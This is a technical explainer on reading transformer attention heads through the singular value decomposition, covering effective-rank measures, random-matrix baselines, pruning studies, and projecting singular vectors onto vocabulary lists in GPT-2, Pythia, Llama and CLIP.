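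Disagreements of this size also occur in real models. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) measured GPT-2's attention matrices, the tables of attention weights between positions, on texts of 1,024 tokens. The median stable rank was 1.18 and the median entropy-based rank was 314. They differ because each matrix has one dominant direction, which keeps the stable rank near 1, and a long tail of weak directions that raises the entropy-based rank.

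Papers use "effective rank" for different measures, an ambiguity that a plot of the full spectrum avoids. *CAST* (2025) cites Roy and Vetterli but describes counting the singular values above some fraction of the largest. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) counts the components needed to reach a given share of the variance, such as 90 per cent. In the worked example, a cut-off at 1 per cent of the largest value gives an effective rank of 2, and a 90 per cent share of the variance gives 1.

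### Random matrices as a baseline

Even a matrix of random numbers has a largest and a smallest singular value, so an analyst needs to know what an untrained matrix of the same shape would look like. For a large $m \times n$ matrix with $m \le n$, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the density of singular values $\nu$:

$$P(\nu) = \frac{n/m}{\pi s^2 n\, \nu} \sqrt{(\nu_+^2 - \nu^2)(\nu^2 - \nu_-^2)}, \qquad \nu_\pm = s\sqrt n\,\Big(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n}\Big).$$

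The density is zero outside the range from $\nu_-$ to $\nu_+$. The value matrix of one GPT-2 small head has 64 rows and 768 columns, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.289. The largest singular value of a random matrix of this shape is only about 1.289/0.711, or 1.8, times the smallest. For a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so the twelve value matrices of a layer, stacked into one 768 × 768 array, would have many singular values near zero even before training.

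The OV matrix needs its own baseline because it is a product of two matrices, so its entries are not independent even if those of its factors are. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post marked as work in progress, simulated the corresponding product for QK matrices with GPT-2's dimensions. The simulated spectrum resembled the Marchenko–Pastur curve but was wider, and its largest values exceeded the limit for a single random matrix. This baseline applies to OV matrices too, because they have the same shapes as QK matrices.

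Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026) prove in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* that the squared singular values of attention matrices do not follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, contrary to earlier work. In their conference slides, they explain that the earlier model treated attention as a matrix of independent random entries, but the scores used to compute it come from a product and are not independent.

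Random-matrix theory gives these approximate baselines for a 64-dimensional head in a model of width 768:

| Random matrix | Largest singular value ÷ smallest | Stable rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian factor | 1.8 | 39 | 59 |
| Product of two independent factors | 2.3 | 31 | 55 |
| Product of two balanced factors | 3.3 | 25 | 49 |

The last row matters because weight decay pushes the two factors towards balance, which makes the OV matrix's singular values the squares of those of $W_V$. So even if each factor looks random by itself, the OV spectrum can be clearly steeper than the baseline for independent factors. A modest departure from that baseline is evidence that training changed the head, but not that the head learned particular features.

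An analyst can build a baseline for a real head by drawing random factors with the same shapes, applying the same normalisation gain and centring, and computing the SVD of their product through the small core. Repeating this a hundred times gives a band of expected values for each position in the spectrum. Dividing every spectrum by its root mean square before computing the band removes differences in overall scale. The analyst can also shuffle the entries of the trained factors instead of drawing random ones, which keeps any unusually large entries but breaks up their arrangement.

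### The exponential spectrum in GPT-2 medium

The original blog post on interpreting OV matrices with the SVD studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and, like GPT-2 small, 64-dimensional heads. It reported that the singular values of an OV matrix fall roughly exponentially after a faster drop over the first few. It presented the slow decline as some evidence that the head uses most of the space available to it.

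The first version of the plot used a logarithmic axis and included the values beyond the 64th, which are zero except for rounding error. The drop at 64 took up most of the axis and made the earlier values look almost level, and commenters disagreed about how to read them. One concluded that nearly all the values were close to either 10 or zero, which would make the matrix approximately a projection and mix its singular vectors together almost arbitrarily. Another suspected that the scale was hiding a steep initial drop and suggested a linear axis.

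One of the authors replotted only the first 64 values, which fell to about 0.6, and argued that no two neighbours were close enough to make their vectors unstable. The correction rules out the projection reading, but the instability argument is stronger for the largest values than for the smallest. If 64 values fall evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 0.6, the gap between neighbours is 0.44 at the top and 0.03 at the bottom. The same small change to the matrix could therefore turn the last vectors about sixteen times as far as the first.

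The claim about using most of the space depends on the measure, since this idealised spectrum has a stable rank of 12 and an entropy-based rank of 48. The spectrum is still much steeper than that of a random product. Its largest singular value is almost 17 times its smallest, whereas the ratio for a random product at GPT-2 medium's width of 1,024 would be about 2.1 with independent factors and 2.8 with balanced ones.

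### Which matrices depart from randomness

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) compared trained networks with random-matrix predictions and found that large parts of the spectra still looked random after training. It suggested that learned information may be concentrated in the largest singular values and their vectors. The Leipzig physicists Staats, Thamm and Rosenow then applied the approach to language models in *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2024). They treated agreement with random-matrix theory as a "zero-information hypothesis" and looked for places where it fails. An expanded version, *Small Singular Values Matter*, appeared at NeurIPS in 2025.

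Staats and colleagues studied three models: BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole text at once; Pythia-410M, from a family released for research; and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They decomposed the weight matrices of whole layers, not the OV products of single heads.

The first of three tests compares the singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur range. The second examines the singular vectors. In a random matrix, the entries of a singular vector of length $n$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far the actual entries depart from it. Standard tables for this test do not apply because singular vectors must have length one, so the test uses tables generated by sampling random vectors.

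The third test compares the right singular vectors with the activations that enter each layer. For each layer, the researchers computed the covariance matrix of these activations, whose eigenvectors are the main directions along which real inputs lie. For each right singular vector, they recorded the largest dot product with any of these eigenvectors. In 768 dimensions, chance alone gives a value of about 0.1, so only clearly larger overlaps are meaningful.

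Among the attention matrices, the query matrices differed most clearly from random matrices, with many large outlying singular values in both BERT and Llama. In BERT, the key matrices and the first MLP matrix also differed from random ones. When singular values fell above or below the range expected of a random matrix, their singular vectors tended to overlap with the main directions of the data.

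Value and output matrices were closer to random.

| Model | Value matrices | Output matrices |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | spectrum close to random, limited overlap with the data | spectrum close to random, limited overlap with the data |
| Pythia-410M | removing even fairly small singular values hurts the model | only a few singular values matter much; the largest overlap with the data in block 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | the smallest singular values overlap with the data in block 5, less so in block 15 | few outliers; no overlap at the small end in block 5 |

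"Closer to random" is relative. The singular vectors with the largest singular values failed the normality test in BERT's output matrices and in one output matrix from Llama. In the Llama matrix, the vectors with the smallest singular values also failed.

Staats and colleagues offer an explanation for why small singular values matter only in some matrices. In a square random matrix, many singular values are near zero, so the corresponding directions have almost no effect even before training. In a non-square random matrix, all the singular values start well above zero, and training can weaken a direction relative to the others by lowering its value. This could explain the pattern in Llama's value matrices, which have 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns because Llama uses grouped-query attention, whereas those in BERT and Pythia are square. A single head's value matrix is also far from square, so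 its smallest singular values are worth examining too.

These results do not transfer directly to OV matrices, because the spectrum of one factor depends on the head's internal coordinates. The overlap test has the same weakness for output matrices, because their inputs are the heads' internal averages rather than residual-stream vectors. Two factors with ordinary spectra can also combine into a very structured product if the strong directions of one line up with those of the other.

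### What happens when parts of the spectrum are removed

Staats and colleagues also sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type in Pythia, and measured the rise in perplexity (a score for how badly a model predicts text).

Removing the largest tenth of the singular values caused great damage in every matrix type. For query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank gradually as groups of smaller singular values were removed instead, so the model relies on much more than the top few directions of a value matrix. Output matrices were less sensitive overall. In the two large MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

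A second experiment used BERT and BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. When the researchers removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from all matrices except the embeddings and then fine-tuned the model, accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs. When they fine-tuned first and removed the same tenth afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. Removing the largest tenth after fine-tuning reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. According to *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

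The order of fine-tuning and pruning may explain why earlier studies disagree. Hsu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned before pruning and found small singular values essential, whereas Sharma and colleagues (2023) pruned without further fine-tuning and found that removing them could improve performance. Staats and colleagues suggest that safety training may also rely on small singular values, so compression could undo it, but they tested question answering, not safety.

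The smallest singular directions of a fine-tuning update can behave in the opposite way. *Shortcuts in the Tail* decomposed the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. Across three models and four classification tasks, removing these directions reduced the models' reliance on misleading cues and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The findings are compatible because the smallest singular directions of a full weight matrix are generally not the smallest directions of the change that fine-tuning made to it. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* found that such changes can be concentrated in very few directions, with stable ranks mostly between 1 and 2.

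Small singular values can also matter without fine-tuning. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda divided the residual stream into bands using the singular vectors of the embedding and unembedding matrices. The band with the smallest singular values was responsible for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention from other positions. Suppressing large parts of the spectrum did little harm as long as the attention sinks survived.

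A model may also need a matrix that looks random. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained small image classifiers, keeping the first two layers of one frozen at their random starting values. That network reached 46 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.5 per cent for a fully trained version. They then zeroed singular values in those two layers until 80 per cent of the total was gone. The fully trained network still scored 50 per cent, but the one with random layers fell to chance accuracy, because its later layers had learned to use small details of the signal that the random layers passed on. Value and output matrices could play a similar part in a language model, in which case a spectrum near the baseline would be weak evidence of how much the model needs the head.

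### Comparing layers as the residual stream grows

The effective-rank measures can be compared directly between layers because multiplying a matrix by a constant does not change them. Comparing singular values is harder because each layer has its own normalisation gain, which has to be folded in first. Even then, the norm of the residual stream often grows with depth as blocks add to it, so the same output has less effect in a late layer.

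Suppose a fraction $f$ of the normalised input's length lies along read direction $k$. In GPT-2 small, the head attending to that input alone writes a vector of length $\sigma_k \sqrt{768}\, f$ along write direction $k$. A component that reads the stream at a later layer $m$ normalises it first, so the relative size of the contribution is

$$\frac{\sigma_k \sqrt{768}\, f}{\|P x_m\|},$$

where $\|P x_m\|$ is the length of the stream at that layer after subtracting the mean. With a singular value of 2 and $f = 0.1$, the head writes a vector of length 5.5. That is 11 per cent of a stream of length 50, but only 1.1 per cent of a stream of length 500.

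To plot strength against depth, an analyst can multiply each singular value by $\sqrt{768}$ and divide by the typical stream length at the layer of interest. The length right after the head's own block suits questions about local influence, while the length at the end of the model suits questions about the head's direct effect on the prediction. The median length is safer than the mean because the abnormally long vectors that Wang and colleagues studied can inflate the mean.

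Detailed curves by depth are easier to find for QK matrices than for OV matrices. In GPT-2, *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* found that singular values were largest in the earliest layers, declined over roughly the first half of the model, and changed little after that. Most heads had participation ratios close to the random baseline. Larger models had lower ratios, most clearly in the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Heads in the same layer differed greatly, so layer averages hide much of the variation.

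Some details of that draft need checking. It places the end of the decline near layer 18, but the GPT-2 model it describes has twelve layers. It also gives a typical ratio of about 4 between the largest and smallest squared singular values, while independent random factors of that shape would give about 5.4.

Other studies report mixed results. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* found flat QK spectra in all five models it examined. In the three models with 128-dimensional heads, the median head needed 66 to 75 components to reach 90 per cent of the variance. The attention scores on real texts needed only 10 or 11.

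*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that, on real text, 74.7 per cent of the singular values of attention outputs exceeded 1 per cent of the largest, compared with all of them for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The heads' averaging lowered the effective rank, and the output matrix lowered it further. These measurements cover a whole layer's activations, so they do not show whether the spectra of individual OV matrices become steeper with depth. If anything, the blog post on GPT-2 medium suggests that they do not, since one of its authors described the OV spectra as very consistent across heads.

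### Gain and information

The rank of an OV matrix limits how many dimensions can pass through the head, and each singular value is a gain, or scaling factor. Neither measures an amount of information, although researchers often describe a spectrum in terms of information flow. *CAST*, for example, interprets a high effective rank as a layer spreading information across many dimensions.

In exact arithmetic, a direction with a singular value of 0.01 loses no information, because a later matrix can multiply the result by 100 and recover the original number. Without noise, even a rank-one matrix has no fixed limit on how many bits it can transmit, since a single real number can hold any amount of detail.

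The simplest model treats the head as a noisy channel. Suppose the input's component along each read direction is an independent Gaussian signal with variance $p$, and the output picks up independent Gaussian noise with variance $n$ along each write direction. The received component then has variance $\sigma_k^2 p + n$, of which $n$ is noise. Information theory gives half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two as the number of bits that get through, and the directions add up:

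$$I = \frac12 \sum_k \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_k^2\, p}{n}\right).$$

For the worked example with $p = n = 1$, the first direction carries $\frac12 \log_2 46 = 2.76$ bits and the second carries $\frac12 \log_2 6 = 1.29$ bits. The first direction accounts for 90 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values but only 68 per cent of the information. Doubling both singular values would quadruple the squared length of the output but add less than one bit per direction.

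The answer also depends on where the noise enters. If the noise is already in the residual stream before the head reads from it, the head multiplies signal and noise in each direction by the same singular value. The singular values then cancel, the signal-to-noise ratio stays at $p/n$, and each direction in the example carries half a bit. Interference between features in superposition is at least partly of this kind. A trained model run without random sampling has no true noise, so the analyst has to decide what counts as noise before the formula is meaningful. The formula also uses a single value of $p$, although real inputs vary more along some directions than others.

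How much a head carries between positions depends on its attention weights as well as its OV matrix. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the residual-stream vectors, $A$ the attention matrix, and $M$ the OV matrix. With the attention weights fixed, the head applies the linear map $X \mapsto A X M^\top$. The singular values of this map are the products of each singular value of $A$ with each singular value of $M$.

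If $A$ has rank one, the head writes the same vector at every position, apart from a change in scale, no matter how flat its OV spectrum is. The median stable rank of 1.18 for GPT-2's attention matrices suggests that many heads are fairly close to this on long texts. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2025) attribute one form of rank collapse, in which the vectors at different positions become too alike, to the gap between the two largest singular values of the attention matrix. A head that attends only to an opening token that is the same in every text writes a constant vector, which carries no information about the text, even if all 64 singular values of the head's OV matrix are large.

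## Reading singular vectors as lists of words

A head's write directions lie in the same space as the residual stream, so you can multiply each one by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens often share a topic, which suggests what the direction is about. The head's spectrum doesn't contain this information.

### From a direction to a list

The procedure for singular pair $k$ of a prepared OV matrix has five steps.

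1. Fold the gain of the model's final normalisation layer into the unembedding $W_U$, and compute $W_U u_k$. This gives one score per token.
2. List the ten highest and the ten lowest tokens, with their scores.
3. Do the same for the read direction, using the dot product of $v_k$ with each token's normalised embedding.
4. Repeat everything with random matrices of the same shape.
5. Label each list, and record how many of its tokens fit the label.

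In PyTorch, with the arrays `write` and `read` from the earlier code, one row per token in `W_U`, and the normalised embeddings in `E_norm`:

```
w = W_U.double() @ write[:, k]
r = E_norm.double() @ read[:, k]
promoted, suppressed = w.topk(10).indices, (-w).topk(10).indices
read_pos, read_neg = r.topk(10).indices, (-r).topk(10).indices
```

Both ends of each list matter, because a singular pair can write along its direction with either sign. Suppose the two-dimensional toy model has four tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 2) for "fire", (0, 2) for "hot", (2, −1) for "the" and (−1, −2) for "ice". The top write direction, $(1, 3)/\sqrt{10}$, gives them scores of 2.21, 1.90, −0.32 and −2.21. For the input (3, 1), the first singular pair writes (6, 18), which raises the score of "fire" by 42 and lowers that of "ice" by 42. For the input (−3, −1), it lowers "fire" and raises "ice" by the same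 amount. Someone who read only the top of the list would call this a fire direction and miss that it can also promote "ice".

The sign of each pair is arbitrary, so which end comes out on top depends on the software. But an input that matches the positive end of the read list always promotes the positive end of the write list, and likewise for the negative ends.

The write list has a fairly exact meaning. Apart from the final rescaling, it gives the head's direct effect on the next-token scores for each unit written along $u_k$. The read list has a less exact meaning, because a head in a late layer reads vectors that earlier blocks have changed substantially, and these may not resemble any token's embedding.

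### Why the first pair is often about frequency

The original 2022 blog post on this method reported that the first singular vector of an OV matrix almost always has the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) shows the same pattern in its word lists for the last layer of GPT-2 small. In eleven of the twelve heads, the first write direction gives odd strings such as "DragonMagazine" and "cloneembedreportprint", while in head 11.2 it gives Adelaide, Edmonton and Calgary.

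A likely reason is that every token has a frequency, while only a few dozen relate to fire. Moving along a frequency direction shifts the whole prediction between common and unusual words, which is useful in almost any text, so it would make sense for such a direction to have a large singular value. Molina also measured the size of each last-layer head's output for a common noun, and the largest outputs came from heads that promote tokens like "the", "and" and the comma.

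The lengths of the token vectors exaggerate the effect. In GPT-2, the longest embeddings belong to rare strings such as "SPONSORED", and the shortest to words like "at", "in" and "on". GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its unembedding, so a rare string gets a more extreme score than a common word at the same angle. Molina's way of choosing signs adds to this, because for each pair he shows only the end with the largest dot product with any token, which favours the end with the long vectors. Dividing each score by the length of the token's vector gives a useful second reading, although only the undivided scores affect the model's output.

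### The first results, from GPT-2 medium

The 2022 post projected the write directions of OV matrices in GPT-2 medium. Its clearest examples come from layer 22, near the end of the model.

| Head | What the lists contain |
|---|---|
| 22.10 | common words first, then writing, recordings, journals and newspapers, and social media |
| 22.15 | common words first, then playing, musicians and film-makers, and organisations and teams |
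| 22.8 | countries, cities and other places, but also one direction about computer operating systems |
| 22.3 | unrelated but distinct topics, including frost, rain, the undead and dogs |

The authors had the impression that a head tends to cover one broad subject and its singular directions cover parts of that subject. Head 19.5, for example, seemed to be about law, with separate directions for lawsuits, prisons, insurance and marriage. Head 22.3 does not fit this pattern, and they found head 22.2 mostly unreadable except for some punctuation.

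The words at the two ends of a direction usually belonged to the same broad subject. Occasionally they were opposites, such as fire and ice in head 22.3. The authors suggested that opposites can share a direction with little loss because a text is rarely about both at once. This is plausible, but they had not checked whether the residual stream holds such pairs on real text. Their account of head 22.3 is also inconsistent, since one passage places the fire direction in head 22.1 and another treats ice as a separate singular vector.

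The lists became steadily less readable from the late layers to the early ones, and by about layer 5 most had no clear meaning. Those that were still readable were often about form, such as adverbs ending in "-ly", numbers or fragments of words. QK matrices also gave poor results. The proposed explanation was that a head can attend to, for example, the previous token, whatever it is, and there is no reason to expect such a rule to produce a meaningful list of words.

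### What the post counted

The post counted interpretable directions in MLP matrices, although it is often cited as evidence that most singular directions are interpretable. The authors labelled the first 40 directions of all 24 MLP input matrices by hand, 960 in total, which took about six hours. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its tokens fitted one meaning. The share of accepted directions rose with depth. Within a matrix, the first direction usually missed this threshold, the middle ones met it most often, and the later ones met it less often.

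They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP input and output matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. They prompted the model again to check each label, and counted a direction only if it passed both steps. About 40 to 50 per cent of directions passed in early layers and 80 to 90 per cent in late ones. Unlike in the hand count, the share that passed stayed at around 70 to 80 per cent across all 30 positions, which they called a major inconsistency.

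The authors describe both sets of labels as noisy. With too many positive examples in the prompt, GPT-3 invented themes for meaningless lists, and with too many negative ones it rejected everything. If one of the examples was about fire, it tended to find fire everywhere. They had no correct answers to compare with, and some of the examples they gave GPT-3 are themselves debatable. One list of fifteen tokens includes "balloon", "Wind", "feather", "flying", "Wings" and "FAA", and the prompt presents "no shared semantic meaning" as the right answer. By my generous count… 

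ten of the fifteen have to do with flight or wind, just below the threshold for the hand count.

The authors did not do the same for OV matrices, which would have meant labelling 19,200 directions and taken about 100 hours by their estimate. The post's OV evidence therefore consists of examples and the impression that OV lists often start to degrade after about 30 directions.

### Reading both sides

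The post looked only at what heads write. Molina lists read and write tokens together for GPT-2 small, in layers 0, 5 and 11. He found no interpretable heads in layer 0 and one in layer 5, which dealt with politics and chemistry. In layer 11, he considered nine of the twelve heads interpretable. These are some of the pairs from that layer, numbered from zero:

| Pair | Read side | Write side |
|---|---|---|
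| 11.3.1 | Dairy, farm, Veget | USDA, Dairy, cows |
| 11.3.4 | instrument, musical, guitar | Billboard, halftime, Grammy |
| 11.11.4 | burn, burning, burns | burns, burning, burn |
| 11.4.14 | ISTORY, hum, pots | H, H, h |
| 11.4.10 | redits, rossover, ameron | F, K, k |

(Some tokens seem to repeat because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front.)

The read side adds information that the write side lacks. Head 11.3, which Molina labels "Jobs / Industries", responds to words about an industry and promotes related words, whereas head 11.11 mostly promotes the same words it reads. Head 11.4's write side is clearly about single letters, but its read side is much harder to interpret.

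As a check, Molina passed the embeddings of common nouns through each OV matrix. The results mostly agreed with the lists. For example, head 11.4 turned "time" into "b", "k" and "2". But head 11.10, whose lists he labels as first and last names, returned "time", "life" and "world" unchanged. This may be because he added each head's output to the original embedding before decoding it, so the nouns could have come from the embedding and not from the head.

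### Comparing the lists with what heads do

A list is more convincing if it agrees with an independent measurement. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, first measured which heads of Llama 2 7B matter for which kinds of text. They scored each head's contribution by how close it is to the total it is part of, and averaged the scores over 1,000 sentences each from web text, code, several languages and arithmetic. Some heads were important for code or for non-English text and for little else.

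They then projected the write directions of four of these heads. The code heads, 19.17 and 17.25, gave lists about "return", "function", file names, Java, Android and Apple software. Head 23.6, which is most active on non-English text, gave Chinese characters, Russian word endings, and French and Italian words. Head 13.17 is also a non-English head, but its lists match that description less closely. One includes the English words "Queensland", "Sydney" and "bush". Ferrando and Voita show only a few directions from each of these heads, so we can't tell from their examples how often the lists and the measurements disagree.

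In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) also report disagreements. They gave Pythia-6.9B prompts that state a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then ask for the fact. Some heads make the model more likely to repeat the falsehood and others make it more likely to give the true answer. The size of the effect depends on whether the answer is a place, a language or an organisation. The researchers then read the heads' singular vectors to see whether the topics matched these kinds of answer.

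| Head | Measured role | Topics in the lists |
|---|---|---|
| 20.18 | favours the fact, except for organisations | places and languages |
| 21.7 | favours the fact for organisations | food, clothing and hobbies |
| 15.17 | favours the falsehood in general | mostly grammar |
| 19.31 | favours the falsehood, except for organisations | some US geography, some materials |
| 16.17 | favours the falsehood for organisations | hard to interpret, no geography |
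| 24.5 | favours the falsehood for places, the fact for languages | English-speaking Commonwealth countries |

The word lists clearly match the role of head 20.18 and clearly do not match that of head 21.7. Head 15.17 had no special topic to match, so its grammatical lists are compatible with its role. The lists for the other heads are partial matches at best. Campregher and colleagues also write the OV matrix as $W_O W_V$ but project its right singular vectors, which are the read directions in that order. The formula as printed would therefore describe what the heads read, though their code may use the other order.

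### Combinations of concepts in CLIP

A list of nearest words works badly when no single word matches the direction. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that means "a red apple" when the dictionary contains only "red" and "apple". Gentile and colleagues studied a version of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space, and decomposed the OV matrices in the last four layers of its image encoder. With 16 heads per layer and 64 directions per head, this gave 4,096 write directions.

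The method maps each direction into the shared space with the model's own final normalisation and projection. Its algorithm, COMP, then represents the direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a database with about 1.35 million entries.

1. Choose the concept closest to the direction.
2. Subtract the part of the direction that the chosen concepts explain, using only non-negative weights.
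3. Give every remaining concept a score for how well it matches what is left over, plus $\lambda$ times its average similarity to the concepts chosen so far.
4. Add the best one, recompute all the weights, and repeat until there are $K$ concepts.

With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $K = 5$, the first direction of head 20.4 becomes a mixture of "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". All five involve the number two, which isn't itself on the list. The first directions of heads 23.8 and 22.7 are about red and winter, so the first pair of singular vectors isn't necessarily about frequency in a model that doesn't predict words.

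The usual nearest-concept lists were coherent, but summing their concepts reproduced the original directions poorly, and longer lists barely helped. Setting $\lambda$ to zero reproduced the directions well but gave jumbled lists. COMP falls between the two. Its lists are coherent partly because the third step favors concepts that resemble each other, so the high coherence ratings from a language model are weak evidence about the directions. Better evidence is that accuracy hardly fell when Gentile and colleagues replaced the last layer's write directions with their reconstructions.

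The strongest evidence comes from editing the model. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds can be misleading, such as land behind a water bird. GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each direction's concepts relate to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the singular value to zero for directions rated 3 or higher. For comparison, they removed the same number of singular values at random, and also removed whole heads chosen with TextSpan, an earlier method that labels heads from their activations on images.

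| Edit | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular values removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed, using TextSpan | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The labels must therefore be right often enough to be useful, at least as a group. Other edits had much smaller effects. Rescaling directions by their relevance to a task improved classification by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three datasets. An edit meant to stop the model from retrieving unsafe content raised the success rate from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent for unsafe text queries and from 38.9 to 40.4 per cent for unsafe image queries.

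The method finds the directions without using activations, and Gentile and colleagues call it data-free. But it does need the average embedding of a large image dataset to correct for the fact that images and captions occupy different regions of CLIP's shared space.

### When a coherent list is weak evidence

Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 pairs of singular vectors. Each vector gives two lists of words, one from each end, which makes 256 lists per head and 36,864 for the whole model. People are good at finding themes, and with this many lists, some will look meaningful by luck.

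Head 11.4 shows how a few word pairs can suggest a pattern that others don't fit. "ISTORY" goes with "H" and "iegel" with "S", which suggests that the head may supply the missing first letter of a word. But "redits", "rossover" and "ameron" all seem to lack a C, and the head promotes F and K. In head 19.31 of Pythia, Campregher and colleagues describe "aluminum", "algae" and "almond" as organic and non-organic materials. All three also start with "al", and the list alone doesn't show whether the head responds to their meaning or their spelling.

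An analyst could measure a labeller's error rate by mixing real lists with lists from random matrices and having the labeller label them without knowing which is which. The analyst could also add an unrelated word to each list and see whether readers can spot it, a test borrowed from research on topic models. Neither test helps to choose between two labels that fit the same words, which requires finding inputs on which the labels lead to different predictions.

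A second objection is that in early layers, a direction's word list may be meaningless even if the direction has a precise function. The unembedding is made for the residual stream at the end of the model, but a direction written in layer 3 may mostly serve as input to layer 4. Gentile and colleagues found that reconstructions got worse in earlier layers. They suggest that this mismatch could be the reason, or that early layers represent simpler features, for which their dictionary has few entries.

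The mismatch can't explain everything. Heads in layer 0 read token embeddings directly, with only position information added, so the embedding ought to work best on their read side. Yet Molina found nothing interpretable there. These heads may have flat spectra, which would make their singular vectors unstable. The lists would then look random even if the heads just copied the tokens they read.

The hardest objection to answer is that the topics might come from the vocabulary rather than the head. Applying the SVD to a table of which words appear near each other also gives lists of related words, and researchers used this to find topics in documents long before transformers existed. Token embeddings reflect similar statistics. One commenter on the 2022 post observed that the first few principal components of GPT-2's token embeddings are also readable.

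The post reports that the same method found no semantic structure in random Gaussian matrices. This rules out the idea that any direction would give a clear topic, but even a random list should contain an occasional related pair. If token scores follow a normal distribution, the top token out of 50,000 scores about 4.2 standard deviations above average. A token whose embedding has the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the top token's would be expected to score about 3.4 standard deviations above average, which is enough for a place in the top twenty or so.

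A stricter control is to draw random directions from the head's own 64-dimensional write space. If their word lists are as coherent as those of the singular vectors, the topic belongs to the whole space, and splitting it with the SVD added nothing. If the singular vectors' lists are clearly more coherent, the split is meaningful, though it may still reflect which words occur together in text more than what the head does with them.

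Even a correct label describes only part of a singular vector. In the post, converting a singular vector to its top tokens and then converting those tokens back produced a vector with a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the original. By that measure, the tokens account for about a quarter of the original vector's squared length.

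## Comparing what a head reads with what it writes

A head's read and write directions both lie in the residual stream, so we can measure the angle between them. This works even in layers where the word lists are unreadable, because it doesn't involve the vocabulary. As before, we have to fold in the normalisation gain first.

### The angle within a pair

The cosine of the angle between read direction $k$ and its write direction is $u_k \cdot v_k$. The sign of a singular pair is arbitrary, but flipping it reverses both vectors and leaves the cosine unchanged, so the cosine's sign is meaningful.

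The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.036 in GPT-2 small. The largest of 64 random cosines, the number for one head, would be about 0.09 in absolute value, and the largest of 9,216, the number for the whole model, would be about 0.14. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, although it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees.

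If the cosine is close to 1, the head writes the pattern it reads. It copies the pattern when it attends to another position and amplifies it when it attends to its own. If the cosine is close to −1, the head subtracts the pattern. Elhage and colleagues saw some heads with large negative eigenvalues that mostly attend to the current token, and suggested that these heads may delete information to free space in the residual stream. Whether a head removes a pattern completely depends on the singular value. If the residual stream vector has length 100, a singular value of 3.6 cancels the pattern exactly, and a larger one reverses its sign.

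A cosine near zero means the head responds to one pattern and writes a different one. Successor heads, which read a number and promote the next one, are a likely example. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) tests for them by applying a head's OV matrix to the residual stream after the first MLP, unembedding the result, and checking whether the next number is among the top five tokens.

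A head can still copy tokens when the cosine is small. A model can represent a token along one direction when reading it and another when predicting it, and a head that copies tokens then has to convert the first into the second. *Copy Suppression* (2023) allows for this in its study of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small by passing each token's embedding through the first MLP before applying the OV matrix. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, the figure was 78.24 per cent. The head can therefore suppress tokens even if its singular pairs don't have cosines near −1.

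### Principal angles between the two subspaces

The pair cosines can also miss an overlap between the two spaces. The matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

reads the second coordinate and writes the first, and reads the first and writes the second. Both pair cosines are zero, yet the head writes into exactly the space it reads from.

Principal angles compare the whole subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in the read space and any direction in the write space. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on until there are 64. To compute them, take the 64 × 64 table $C$ of cosines between every read direction and every write direction, $C_{jk} = v_j \cdot u_k$. Its diagonal holds the pair cosines, and its singular values are the cosines of the principal angles. With the arrays from the earlier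 code:

```
C = read.T @ write
pair_cos = C.diagonal()
principal_cos = torch.linalg.svdvals(C)
```

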